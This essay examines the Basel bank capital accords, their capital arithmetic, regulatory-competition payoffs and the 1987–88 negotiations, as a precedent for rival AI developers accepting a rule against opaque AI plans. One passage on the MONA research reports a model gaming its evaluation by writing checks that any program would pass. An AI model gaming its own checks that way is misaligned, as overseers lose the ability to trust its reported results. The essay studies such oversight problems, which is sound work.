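# The Basel bank capital accords as a model for rivals accepting costly AI safety rules

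## What a bank capital rule limits, and what a limit on opaque AI plans would be

The Basel accords are international standards for bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued Basel I in 1988, replaced it with Basel II in 2004, and reworked the standards as Basel III between 2010 and 2017, after the financial crisis. The accords limit how much a bank can borrow against its capital, and so how much its owners can earn in a good year. Governments adopted a common rule even though each had reason to fear that a strict rule at home would send business to banks abroad.

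AI developers may come to face a similar choice. An AI system can propose a plan that would work well but that no human can understand. A developer that refuses to act on such plans loses their benefits, and it loses more if its rivals do act on them. The banking agreement's value as a precedent for a shared refusal depends first on what a capital rule takes away and from whom.

### One bank in numbers

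A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of assets. Depositors supplied $700 million of the funding, other lenders $260 million and the owners $40 million. The owners' $40 million is the bank's capital. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, is 25.

| Asset | Amount ($m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 240 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
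| Home mortgages | 360 | 50% | 180 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts when a supervisor calculates required capital. The weights in the table are broadly those Basel I gave such assets in rich countries. Basel I required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Up to half of that could be weaker forms of capital than shareholders' money, which the example ignores. The bank's risk-weighted assets come to $500 million, so it needs $40 million of capital, which is what it has. A bank of the same size that lent only to companies would need $80 million, and one that owned only government bonds would need none.

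Supervisors could have set a plain limit on leverage instead. In the first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the Basel Committee argued that risk weights allow a fairer comparison between countries whose banks do different kinds of business, can cover commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and avoid penalizing banks for holding safe, easily sold assets. The committee admitted to some "broad-brush judgements" in choosing the weights. The plain limit came back as a binding minimum only after 2008.

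A capital rule governs where a bank's money comes from and leaves open what the bank does with it. The owners' $40 million is out in loans and bonds along with everyone else's money, not in a vault. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, put the belief that capital sits idle first in their list of errors. Admati (2024) was still correcting this error in a letter to American bank regulators, where she cited a senator who had told a hearing that capital would be "on the sidelines" and out of reach of borrowers.

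Suppose the bank had begun with $15 million of capital, 3% of its risk-weighted assets, and a new rule required 8%. It could sell assets until the weighted total fell to $187.5 million, which would cut lending severely. It could sell $25 million of new shares and repay $25 million of debt, leaving its loans unchanged. Or it could sell the same shares and buy government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero. Admati and colleagues use these three responses to show that a higher requirement does not automatically reduce lending. Risk weights also allow a fourth response, which their simplified example leaves out: the bank can swap company loans for government bonds, which lowers its capital requirement without shrinking its balance sheet.

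### Why the owners object

Banks resist the second and third responses because of how they affect what the owners earn. Suppose the bank's assets bring in 4.4% a year before it pays interest, and its depositors and lenders charge 4%.

| | Capital at 3% of risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ($m) | 15 | 40 |
| Borrowed money ($m) | 985 | 960 |
| Earnings on assets ($m) | 44.0 | 44.0 |
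| Interest ($m) | 39.4 | 38.4 |
| Profit ($m) | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Return on capital | 31% | 14% |
| Return if assets earn only 3.4% | −36% | −11% |

The loans are the same and the earnings on them are the same. Profit is even a little higher at 8%, because the bank pays less interest. But the owners have put in more than twice as much money, and their return falls by more than half. In general, if assets earn *a*, debt costs *r*, and the bank has debt *D* and capital *E*, then

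return on capital = *a* + (*D*/*E*)(*a* − *r*).

The ratio *D*/*E* multiplies the gap between what the assets earn and what the debt costs. In a good year the gap is positive and a thinly capitalised bank earns a high return on its equity, but in a bad year the same ratio magnifies the loss, as the last row shows. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the bank with $40 million of equity still has $20 million left, while the bank with $15 million owes $5 million more than it owns.

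A manager whose bonus depends on return on capital will dislike the move from 3% to 8%. It is less clear that the owners lose anything. Admati and colleagues, economists at Stanford and the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, argue that they do not, because more capital makes each share less risky and investors should therefore accept a lower return. In their example, a bank with capital at 10% of assets pays shareholders 15% and lenders 5%, an average cost of 6%. At 20% capital, the risk per share halves and shareholders accept 10%, so the average cost is still 6%. The result goes back to Modigliani and Miller's 1958 theorem that, taxes, subsidies and other frictions aside, a firm's mix of debt and shares divides up its risk without changing the total.

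### Whose cost it is

Admati and colleagues concede that the bankers have a point about taxes and subsidies. Most tax systems let a firm deduct interest but not dividends. If the invented bank replaces $25 million of debt with shares, it loses a deduction of $1 million a year and, at a tax rate of 25%, pays $250,000 more in tax. Lenders who expect the state to rescue a bank also charge it less than its risk warrants. If that expectation lowers the interest rate by 0.2 percentage points on $960 million of borrowing, it saves the bank $1.9 million a year, about a third of its profit, and the saving shrinks as borrowing shrinks. Existing shareholders also lose when new capital makes old debt safer, because the lenders benefit from the added protection without paying for it.

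These costs fall on the bank's owners, but society as a whole does not lose what they lose. The $250,000 goes to the treasury, and taxpayers no longer carry the risk behind the lost rescue subsidy. Society may well gain, since failing banks damage people who never dealt with them. If a bank with capital at 3% of assets loses $1 million, it must sell more than $33 million of assets to get back to 3%. A bank at 12.5% must sell $8 million to get back to 12.5%. Such sales push down prices for every other bank that owns similar assets. Admati and colleagues compare the tax advantage of bank debt to a subsidy for pollution.

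Not everyone accepts that the social cost is close to nil. DeAngelo and Stulz, whom the paper answers in a footnote, hold that people value bank deposits for their convenience and accept a low return on them, so a bank that funds itself with shares produces less of something useful. Hellwig replies that their model requires unlimited demand for deposits and perfectly safe assets to back them. Adair Turner, who then chaired Britain's financial regulator and favoured far more capital, thought it fairly clear that the tax bias would make long-term credit more expensive. Admati and colleagues answer that credit isn't really cheap if its low price depends on someone else bearing the risk, and that a government wanting to help small firms borrow can subsidise those loans directly.

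Their case seems strongest on taxes and guarantees, where the transfer is simple accounting. It is weaker on how fully shareholders lower their demands when a bank becomes safer, which they call notoriously hard to establish from market data. The distinction between a lost subsidy and a real loss still matters for using Basel as a precedent. Banks fight both equally hard, so the accords are good evidence that rival firms can end up under a rule that hurts their profits. They are much weaker evidence that rival states will accept a rule that makes their economies poorer.

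### Two regulators

Costs that fall only on a bank's owners can still stop a government from acting if the owners' competitors are abroad. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagined two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If both sets of shareholders want a 50% return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. (The example assumes that shareholders want the same return from a riskier bank, which Admati and colleagues deny. Even if they are right, the tax and rescue subsidies give the bank with less capital an edge.) Kapstein observed that states had often loosened their rules to give their banks this kind of advantage.

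Two countries, North and South, each choose a strict or a lax capital rule. A strict rule is worth 3 in avoided crises to the country that adopts it. If one country is strict and the other lax, business worth 5 moves from the strict country to the lax one. The table shows this dilemma, with North's result first in each cell.

| | South strict | South lax |
|---|---|---|
| **North strict** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
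| **North lax** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If South is strict, North gets 5 from being lax and 3 from being strict. If South is lax, North gets 0 from being lax and −2 from being strict. Being lax is better for North either way, and the same is true for South, so both are lax and get 0, though each would get 3 if both were strict. Marquez and Dell'Ariccia (2001), in *Competition Among Regulators*, derive a similar result from a fuller model, in which regulators care about both the stability and the profits of their banks. The gains from a common regulator rise as the two financial systems become more integrated, and countries lose less by giving up independence when they are similar.

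In the table, each country does better with the lax rule whenever *b*, the business that moves, is larger than *s*, the safety a strict rule brings. Here *b* is 5 and *s* is 3. If *b* were 2, each country would choose the strict rule whatever its neighbour did, and nobody would need an accord. There are serious arguments that *b* is smaller than regulators suppose. Admati argues that success abroad is not a proper aim of policy when taxpayers' subsidies pay for it, which implies that a government should subtract the subsidy before counting the business as a gain.

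Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, go further and suggest that a stricter rule can attract business. In their model, borrowers cannot tell good banks from bad ones. A stricter rule drives out the weakest banks, and borrowers pay more to deal with those that remain. When requirements start out low, this can outweigh the cost of the extra capital. They point to Switzerland, which set a core capital ratio of 10% for its largest banks, well above Basel III, and whose banks' share of European private lending rose from under 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015. This evidence is only suggestive, because the franc's steep climb against the euro may account for part of the rise, and banks elsewhere in Europe had troubles of their own. Still, several countries went beyond the Basel minimum after 2008, which a simple race to the bottom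 cannot explain.

### A committee without legal power

An accord between North and South would help only if each expected the other to keep it, and the Basel Committee cannot force anyone to keep its accords. According to its *Charter*, the Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, usually meets three times a year, and has its secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its membership has grown to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, by the Polish supervisor KNF. Members commit to apply the standards at home by an agreed date and to let other members review how they did so. The standards are minimums, and any member may set stricter ones.

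A Basel standard therefore binds a bank only once the bank's country has written it into law or regulation. In the United States, three federal agencies propose a rule, invite public comments, and then decide; Admati's letter was one such comment. A government that delays or changes the terms breaks a promise to the other members but does not violate a treaty. The promise alone also does not change the payoffs in the table, since a country that trusts its neighbour to be strict still earns 5 by being lax. Something other than the accords' legal form must have made governments keep to them.

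### Plans that nobody can follow

The AI counterpart to a leverage limit starts from a proposal by Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He argues for dividing a large task among separate roles, in what he calls an open agency, rather than handing it to a single system that plans, decides and acts by itself. Several generative models propose competing plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate systems with fixed tasks and budgets then carry it out in steps while others monitor the results. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. Because a plan has to pass from one role to another, it has to exist as a description outside the system that produced it. Drexler adds in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

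An opaque plan is a course of action that an AI system proposes and whose reasons or effects competent humans cannot follow. In the single-system case, the plan may never leave the machine. Writing it down does not always solve the problem, because people can read every step and still not understand what the steps are for. The usual example is the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only afterwards that it was brilliant. Drexler himself says only that humans "may" be able to interpret plan descriptions, and he adds caveats.

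Go defines winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move, but most work has no such exact definition of success. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that an incomprehensible strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a bad strategy that was scored wrongly, and that humans cannot reliably tell which. Their method, proposed at Google DeepMind, trains a system on an overseer's forecast of whether each step will prove useful, and never on later outcomes. The system then has no reason to learn long schemes that its overseer does not understand. They acknowledge that it will also fail to learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good. They did not recommend accepting this loss for the systems of early 2025, whose dangers they thought limited.

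*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), an older paper on robot planning, found a milder version of the same trade-off. Plans that matched what a human onlooker expected were less efficient for the robot than the best plan available. The robot could keep the best plan if it explained itself at greater length, but this shifted some of the burden to the human, who had to take in the explanation.

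Drexler expects no such penalty. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* holds that open agencies work at any level of ability, and that smarter systems in each role produce better results. This is plausible for the division of roles, but it does not settle what happens when the proposing models produce an excellent plan, the critics endorse it, and the people in charge still cannot see why it should work. They can reject the plan and lose the benefit, or accept it on the critics' word without any human understanding it.

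Developers who share a legibility rule let their AI systems act only on plans whose reasons and effects competent humans can follow.

The payoff table also works with developers in place of countries. Here *s* is the harm that the rule prevents, and *b* is the business that goes to whoever acts on plans the others turn down. The comparison is less neat on the question of who bears the loss. Some of the apparent gain from opacity may be illusory, like a return on capital inflated by subsidies. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, a model that had to write both a program and the checks on it learned under ordinary training to write checks that anything would pass. It scored higher than the model trained on an overseer's foresight, but its programs were worse. However, if an AI system devised a sound treatment for a disease and no doctor could follow the reasoning, refusing it would deprive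 patients of a real benefit, and no treasury would recover what they lost. Admati and colleagues can say that most of what bank owners lose under a capital rule goes to someone else, but nobody can yet say the same about what is lost by requiring legible plans.

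## How the United States, Britain and ten other countries agreed in 1987 and 1988

The accord grew out of bad loans to Latin America. Large American banks had lent heavily to governments there, and from 1982 several of those governments could not pay. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. A loss of about 71 cents on each dollar of those loans would have used up the nine banks' combined capital. Each of the dozen largest banks had lent between 83% and 263% of its capital to five heavily indebted countries in the region.

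The American government worked through the International Monetary Fund, which lends to states that cannot meet their foreign payments. The Fund would give the debtors new credit so they could keep paying the banks, and the banks would reschedule old loans and make some new ones. The Fund needed 47% more money for this, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Public money was in effect taking over part of the banks' risk. Congress agreed to provide the American share but demanded tighter bank supervision and more bank capital in return.

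Congress wrote those demands into a law of November 1983. The law's declaration of policy, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2016), names "imprudent lending practices or inadequate supervision" as a danger to the American economy and to those of other nations. Its section on capital, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, required each federal banking agency to make banks achieve and maintain adequate capital. Under another clause (*12 USC 3907*), the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary "shall encourage" the authorities of other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen the capital of banks that lend internationally.

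The banks had fought the higher requirement by pointing out that foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, faced looser rules. According to Oatley, Congress responded by linking higher capital at home to the completion of an international agreement. The law's wording is weaker, since it instructs the American agencies to encourage other governments but does not excuse them from acting if those governments refuse. The link was political, because the agencies had a legal duty to raise capital requirements but faced banks with a plausible argument against the United States doing so alone.

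### Slow work in Basel

The obvious place to encourage other governments was the Basel Committee, then usually called the Cooke Committee after its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England. In May 1984 the two officials whom Congress had named, Paul Volcker of the Federal Reserve and Donald Regan of the Treasury, signed a paper on improving international capital standards, but little followed. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a study of Japan's part in the accord, reports that American regulators grew frustrated with the other members' reluctance to commit.

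The Committee did do some technical groundwork. Its members could not agree on what counted as capital, so in the early 1980s they sorted the national definitions into tiers, which let them compare countries' figures. In 1986 they published a paper on business that does not appear on a bank's balance sheet. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, notes that the Committee meant the paper to encourage a coordinated response and said expressly that it was prescribing nothing. She thought the underlying difficulty was the one in the two-country table, where the supervisors all wanted sound banks but each also wanted its own banks to do well against the others'.

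Meanwhile several countries had begun to take risk into account in their own capital rules. France introduced a capital standard related to risk in 1979, the Bank of England adopted a formal one in 1980, and German law recognised some differences in risk by 1985. The United States still compared capital with total balance-sheet assets, regardless of how risky they were.

### A proposal the American banks resisted

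The American rule was becoming outdated. Jeffrey Bardos, who recounted the negotiations in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1988), described how large banks had expanded business that the rule did not cover. A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its customer fails to. It carries much the same risk as a loan, but the rule required no capital for it. At the ten largest banking organisations, such letters grew from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% by the middle of 1985. Interest rate swaps, new in 1981, had reached 14% of assets, and foreign exchange contracts 105%. These last two percentages use the face value of the contracts, which greatly overstates what a bank could lose on them. The rule also required as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a company loan, which gave banks a reason to own fewer Treasury bonds.

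In the summer of 1985 the three federal agencies that supervise banks began work on a risk-based measure, and in January 1986 they published it for comment. Most respondents supported it in principle, but many said it would put American banks at a disadvantage at home and abroad unless foreign banks faced similar requirements.

*Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*, a January 1987 news report in the Christian Science Monitor, gave figures for the complaint. American banks had to keep capital of at least 6% of assets, and Japanese banks only about 2%. Suppose shareholders want a return ten percentage points higher than lenders do. A $20 million loan then has to earn $120,000 a year on top of the cost of borrowing if the bank funds 6% of it with capital, but only $40,000 if it funds 2%, so the bank with less capital could charge the borrower $80,000 a year less. This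 probably exaggerates the advantage, because investors should want a higher return from a bank with less capital, and because the 2% leaves out Japanese banks' large unrealised gains on shares they owned. But the newspaper also reported that the world's four largest banks were now Japanese, which bankers could take as evidence of an advantage without working out the cost of capital.

Tamura, drawing on Kapstein's account, writes that the agencies could keep negotiating in Basel, impose their own standard regardless, or extend it piece by piece to countries that already had something like it. The agencies chose the third option and went to London.

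### London and New York go first

The Bank of England had its own reasons to work with the Americans. London was opening up its securities markets in 1986, and the Bank wanted a better way to deal with off-balance-sheet business. It disliked the capital standard then taking shape in the European Community, and a joint position with the Americans would give it more bargaining power. Thinly capitalised Japanese banks were also competing hard in the City. In the autumn of 1986, the heads of banking supervision at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve, Brian Quinn and William Taylor, began to negotiate.

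The negotiators' main difficulty was defining capital. The Americans counted certain convertible bonds that the British did not, and the British counted some perpetual preferred shares that the Americans did not. They agreed to count both, up to a limit. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) allows a bank to count shareholders' money and retained earnings without limit. It caps the disputed instruments at half of that amount after subtracting intangible assets, such as the premium paid to buy another firm. A bank with $100 million of unlimited capital and $10 million of intangibles could therefore count at most $45 million of the disputed instruments.

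The two countries published the proposal on 8 January 1987. It had five risk weights, 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%, and converted each off-balance-sheet commitment into an equivalent amount of lending. The supervisors would later set a minimum ratio for all banks, and would give each bank a higher, confidential minimum of its own. The two countries had similar ideas, but their rules still differed. British banks would apply a weight of 25% to loans to local authorities, while American banks would apply 50% to most loans to states and cities. Two of the three American agencies also disagreed, in a footnote, with the treatment of long-term Treasury bonds.

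The Bank of England's accompanying notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), attributed the initiative to growing demands from international banks for common supervision. It expressed hope that other countries, "notably Japan" and the rest of the Committee's members, would follow.

American bankers objected. Ira Stepanian, president of the Bank of Boston, complained to the Federal Reserve that the deal left out a major part of world banking, including Japan, which had seven of the ten largest banks. The agencies evidently saw his point, since Lichtenstein reports that they published draft regulations to carry out the joint proposal but put off final action until more countries joined. Until then, Britain and the United States had only made a public offer.

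### From two countries to twelve

According to Tamura, the approach to Japan had started before the announcement. In November 1986 Gerald Corrigan, head of the New York Fed, asked Toyoo Gyoten, the vice minister in charge of international finance at Japan's Ministry of Finance, to send officials to discuss capital rules. Three officials had dinner with Corrigan in New York in early December. He told them that an Anglo-American agreement was coming, but not what was in it, and asked whether Japan might be interested in joining. They went home without giving an answer.

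In April 1987 the Basel Committee took up the joint proposal and decided to move quickly. The Japanese representatives objected to using it as the starting point because it excluded their banks' unrealised gains on shares, and the Germans objected to any loosening of the definition of capital. In June, at a meeting in Brussels, Japan accepted a common standard in principle. In September American, British and Japanese regulators settled the main points in London, including a concession on the share gains. In December, eleven months after the joint proposal, the Committee published proposals in the name of all its members. Its summary, *Proposals for International Convergence of capital measurement and standards* (1987), records that the central bank governors of the leading industrial countries had given the Committee the task.

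Bardos thought the definition of capital was perhaps the hardest issue throughout. Changing the definition changes how strong a country's banks look to investors, even if the banks themselves stay the same, so each delegation had a reason to defend its own definition. Common shareholders' equity was the only item that every supervisor in the negotiations accepted as capital. The Committee made it the basis of a first tier, or core capital, and allowed the various national items in a second tier that could be no larger than the first. The same approach had been used to compare figures in the early 1980s and to reconcile the British with the Americans.

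Banks and foreign supervisors then had about six months to comment. The Basle Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, issued on 11 July 1988, describes its response. The December draft had treated most foreign governments alike, as riskier than a bank's own government. Banking associations in every member country asked the Committee to distinguish stronger borrowers from weaker ones. The Committee put members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in the stronger group, along with a few countries that had special lending arrangements with the International Monetary Fund. It called this division clearly defined, "albeit arbitrary". It also extended the lower risk weight for home mortgages to rented housing, after member countries with few owner-occupiers had found the original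 version of little use.

The Committee refused to reopen the definition of capital, on the grounds that the changes banks wanted would either dilute the quality of the capital or upset the competitive balance of the deal. One member country dissented because it wanted a stricter definition that counted only core capital, and it promised to keep pressing for this. The Committee did not name the country, but it was probably Germany, given the position Tamura reports German regulators took in April 1987.

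### What they agreed

Twelve countries backed the final text of July 1988: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Luxembourg belonged to the Group of Ten, which had eleven members. The Basel Committee's two objectives were that the framework should "strengthen the soundness and stability of the international banking system", and that it should be fair and consistent across countries, with a view to "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

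By the end of 1992 an international bank had to have capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and at least half of that had to be core capital. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990. Before then there was no common minimum, but a bank below the target was not to let its ratio fall, even temporarily. The hypothetical bank with $500 million of risk-weighted assets would have needed $36.25 million at the interim date and $40 million at the end, at least $20 million of it core. Banks that needed more capital had four and a half years to retain profits or sell shares, so none had to sell loans in a hurry.

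Cooke later said the Committee had set the 8% figure "by the seat of the pants". Tamura, who quotes him, found no economic derivation behind it. The Japanese delegation had expected something between 7% and 9% and did not object. The figure was roughly what relatively well-capitalised banks already had. If that is right, those banks gave up very little by agreeing to it, and the others had to make most of the adjustment.

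The five risk weights became 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and each supervisor kept some freedom in applying the rules. It could give its own government's bonds a weight of zero, or a low weight to reflect the risk that interest rates would rise. It could choose among four weights for loans to its own country's local authorities. It could also decide whether to make banks subtract any shares they owned in other banks from their capital, a rule that would prevent two banks from inflating their capital by buying each other's shares. The Committee expected the differences in weights to have a negligible effect on overall ratios.

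Any country could also set stricter rules than the framework required, even if this put its own banks at a disadvantage. The American agencies at first proposed a 100% risk weight for home mortgages, where the framework allowed 50%. Property prices had fallen sharply in some regions, and the agencies did not want the rule to favour one sector of the economy. For the hypothetical bank, with its $360 million of mortgages, the American proposal would have raised risk-weighted assets from $500 million to $680 million and required capital from $40 million to $54.4 million.

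Although the framework was not legally binding, Lichtenstein called it "a quite extraordinary achievement" for the supervisors to have moved from encouragement to a detailed common standard in under two years. She was right about how far they had moved, but too hopeful in believing that the agreement left no room for competitive laxity, as banks' later evasion of the risk weights showed.

### Why they agreed

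Kapstein, writing soon after the agreement, attributed it to a combination of market pressure, leadership by powerful states and what he called consensual knowledge, meaning experts' shared understanding of the problem. New financial instruments had made national rules less effective, and supervisors had come to see the risks in the same way. The United States and Britain then took the lead.

Shared knowledge best explains the form of the accord. It used risk weighting, which the French and the British had been using for years and which the Americans adopted partly to come into line with them. If the strongest country had exported its own rule, the accord would have used the American ratio of capital to total assets. The tiered definition of capital also came out of the Committee's own technical work. Shared knowledge explains the date much less well. Everyone knew by 1984 that the large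 banks were short of capital, but the Committee still made little headway. The big change between then and 1987 was that the American and British governments acted outside it. Kapstein's explanation therefore depends a good deal on leadership, a term that leaves open whether the others followed because the example was persuasive or because staying out would have done them too much harm.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians had to satisfy both voters who wanted safer banks and bankers who did not want to pay for the added safety. An international rule let the politicians pass part of the cost to the bankers' foreign competitors. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the accord offered no joint gains and moved income from Japanese banks to American ones. They say Japan signed only because the United States used its financial market power to make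 keeping the existing rules impossible.

This explanation fits the early events well. The demand came from Congress, the banks named Japan as the problem, and the agencies twice held back a domestic rule because foreign banks were not subject to it. It fits other facts poorly. The American proposal of 1986 responded at least as much to the growth of off-balance-sheet business as to Japanese competition. Britain had its own reasons to take part, including a dispute with Brussels unrelated to American bankers. Seven of the Committee's twelve countries belonged to the European Community, and the European members had been working on their own common capital ratio. It's also hard to see Germany as a victim of redistribution if it was the member asking for a stricter definition of capital.

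In his later article, Oatley argues more generally that common rules exist mainly to calm banks' fears about competition, because each government can supervise its own banks and financial integration creates no new market failure that would require a common rule. This argument depends heavily on whether one country's bank failures damage other countries. Tamura thinks they do, because banks lend so much to each other across borders. If so, a country that makes its banks hold more capital also protects its neighbours. But Oatley's conclusion doesn't quite follow even if there are no such spillovers. In the two-country table, a strict rule benefits only the country that adopts it, yet fear of losing business still leaves both countries lax when both would prefer to be strict.

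David Singer's *Capital Rules* (2004) focuses on the regulators. A regulator has to keep banks safe enough that the legislature doesn't step in, and profitable enough that the banks don't complain to the legislature. In ordinary times some domestic rule will meet both requirements. When confidence in the banks falls while foreign competition rises, there may be no such rule, so the regulator looks for an international one.

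This closely describes the American agencies in 1986. Congress had ordered them to make banks hold more capital, the banks objected that foreigners would undercut them, and within months the agencies had set aside their own draft and were negotiating with the Bank of England. It also explains why the agencies refused to finish the joint rule before others joined, which would be odd if safety had been their only concern. But Singer explains less well why a country that was doing well without a common rule would agree to one than why a regulator would ask for it. Japanese banks, for example, were growing fast and had excellent credit ratings, and Japan's legislature was not demanding more capital.

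### What a threat over market access changes

In the previous section's two-country table, a strict rule was worth 3 to the country that adopted it, and business worth 5 moved from a strict country to a lax one. Here North stands for the United States and Britain together, and South for Japan. In 1986 American banks already had to hold capital of at least 6% of assets, while Japanese banks could operate with much less. The starting point was therefore closer to the cell where North is strict and South is lax, which gives North −2 and South 5, than to the cell where both are lax.

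From there, a common strict rule takes North from −2 to 3 and South from 5 to 3. The total doubles from 3 to 6, but South loses 2 and has no reason to sign. If both sides start out lax, each gains 3 from the accord. Much of Kapstein's disagreement with Oatley and Nabors may be about which of these cells to treat as the status quo.

Now suppose North closes its markets to banks from a country with a lax rule. South's banks lose business worth 4. North wins back some customers but loses some of the lending and activity that foreign banks brought, for a net gain of 1.

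| | South strict | South lax |
|---|---|---|
| **North strict, closed to banks from lax countries** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **North lax** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If North is strict, South now gets 3 from being strict and 1 from being lax, so it adopts the rule. In general, if exclusion costs the outsider *m*, the outsider will join when

*s* > *b* − *m*, or equivalently *m* > *b* − *s*.

With *b* at 5 and *s* at 3, the threat of exclusion is enough if exclusion would leave South worse off by more than 2. The loss has to exceed only the difference between what South gains from being lax and the safety it would get from the strict rule anyway, not the whole gain.

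The size of *m* depends on how much of its business the outsider does in the markets that might close to it. This is one reason the partnership with Britain mattered. If only the New York market had closed, a Japanese bank could have moved much of its international business to London. Japanese banks did more than a third of the world's international lending, so exclusion from both cities would have hurt them far more. Likewise, exclusion would not threaten an AI developer outside a legibility rule if it had few customers in the countries that excluded it.

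South also has to believe that North would carry out its threat to close its markets. In the table it would, because North gets −1 if it closes them and −2 if it does not. If closing them left North worse off than keeping them open, South could ignore the threat. Nobody in 1987 could have been sure which was true of the United States. Japanese banks were large lenders to American companies, and shutting them out would have pleased rival banks but made borrowing more expensive for some of those companies.

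Once South is strict, North could also gain by going back to a lax rule, which would earn it 5, and its own threat doesn't prevent this. If South can close its markets in return, and doing so also lowers the lax country's payoff by 4, North would get only 1, and each country does best to stay strict while the other does. Domestic law can serve the same purpose. Congress had made it difficult for the American agencies to let bank capital fall, which gave other governments some reason to expect the United States to keep the bargain. But even when both countries can threaten, both staying lax is also a stable outcome, because a country that turns strict on its own is still worse off. To leave that outcome, one country has to move first and be believed, which is why the leadership Kapstein describes matters.

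### How explicit the threat was

None of the official texts contains a threat to close a market. Congress told American officials to "encourage" other governments. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve wrote in their joint paper and the accompanying notice that they hoped others would follow. Bardos wrote in his account for the New York Fed that senior Japanese officials had already indicated, in public and in private, that they were committed to cooperating on banks' financial strength, which made an agreement among the three largest financial centres seem achievable. Lichtenstein wrote of the need to persuade Japan and Western Europe, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that analysts expected lobbying.

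The closest thing to pressure in print is the Bank of England's statement, in the notice of January 1987, that the common minimum would apply to "all banks in both countries". On a plain reading, that would include a Japanese bank's subsidiary in London or California. It is unclear whether it would cover a branch, which has no separate capital, and requiring a bank to hold more capital is in any case much less severe than excluding it.

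The Japanese banks, however, perceived the proposal as a real threat of market closure, according to Tamura, who interviewed regulators and bankers in Japan and Britain. They disliked the proposal and suspected that it was meant to slow their growth, but exclusion from New York and London would have been a disaster for their international business, so they concentrated on getting better terms. Tamura's account is good evidence of what the banks feared, but not that an American or British official ever told them they would be shut out.

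The fear that Japanese banks would be shut out was reasonable. Host governments decide which foreign banks may operate in their markets, and in 1987 the American and British authorities were plainly unhappy about Japanese competition. They could exert pressure without making an explicit threat. But the American agencies would not even impose the joint rule on their own banks until more countries had agreed. Since they hesitated to go ahead without Japan, it is not obvious that they were about to expel Japanese banks for staying out. Oatley and Nabors seem right that market power meant Japan could not comfortably ignore the proposal, but the evidence for a deliberate ultimatum is much weaker.

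Japan's government was also partly willing to agree. Tamura found that Ministry of Finance officials were themselves worried about how little capital stood behind their banks' foreign lending and how poorly the banks managed risk. The ministry had tried to raise capital ratios at home, but the banks had not complied. It now used the foreign demand as a new argument with the banks while bargaining with the Americans on their behalf.

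## How Japan was brought in, and what its compliance was worth

An accord without Japan would have left out the banks whose competition had done the most to prompt it. Tamura reports that Japanese banks held 5% of international bank assets in 1980, 23% in 1984 and 38% in 1988, when the American share was about a third of Japan's. At the end of 1987, Japanese banks supplied 13% of commercial and industrial loans in the United States, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. They owned 424 branches in California alone.

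Japan's banks had expanded on very little capital. In 1986 the Ministry of Finance issued guidance asking banks to hold capital of at least 4% of assets, but it had no legal power to punish those that fell short. In March 1987 all 13 city banks, the large commercial banks, were below the minimum, with ratios between 2.59% and 3.59%. Six months later, eight of them had even lower ratios.

The guidance also contained a second test, for banks with branches abroad, on which the same banks looked strong. It set a target ratio of 6%, weighted foreign assets by risk, and let a bank count 70% of its unrealised gains on shares as capital. Japanese banks had long owned shares in their corporate customers and listed them in their accounts at the purchase price, so any rise in price since then was an unrealised gain. Mitsubishi Bank's ratio was 3.2% on the first test and 11.3% on the second.

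The ministry therefore wanted a rule that its banks could not ignore, but also one that counted gains on shares so that the banks would not lose their position abroad.

### Counting gains on shares

The joint American and British proposal left these gains out. When an American delegation came to Japan in June 1987, the ministry's officials showed it that the proposed formula would give Japanese banks very low ratios, American banks higher ones and British banks the highest. They then pointed out that Moody's gave its top grade to nine Japanese banks but to only one large American bank, J.P. Morgan, and rated BankAmerica below investment grade. The formula looked doubtful because it ranked the Japanese banks below American banks with worse credit ratings, and the Americans made concessions.

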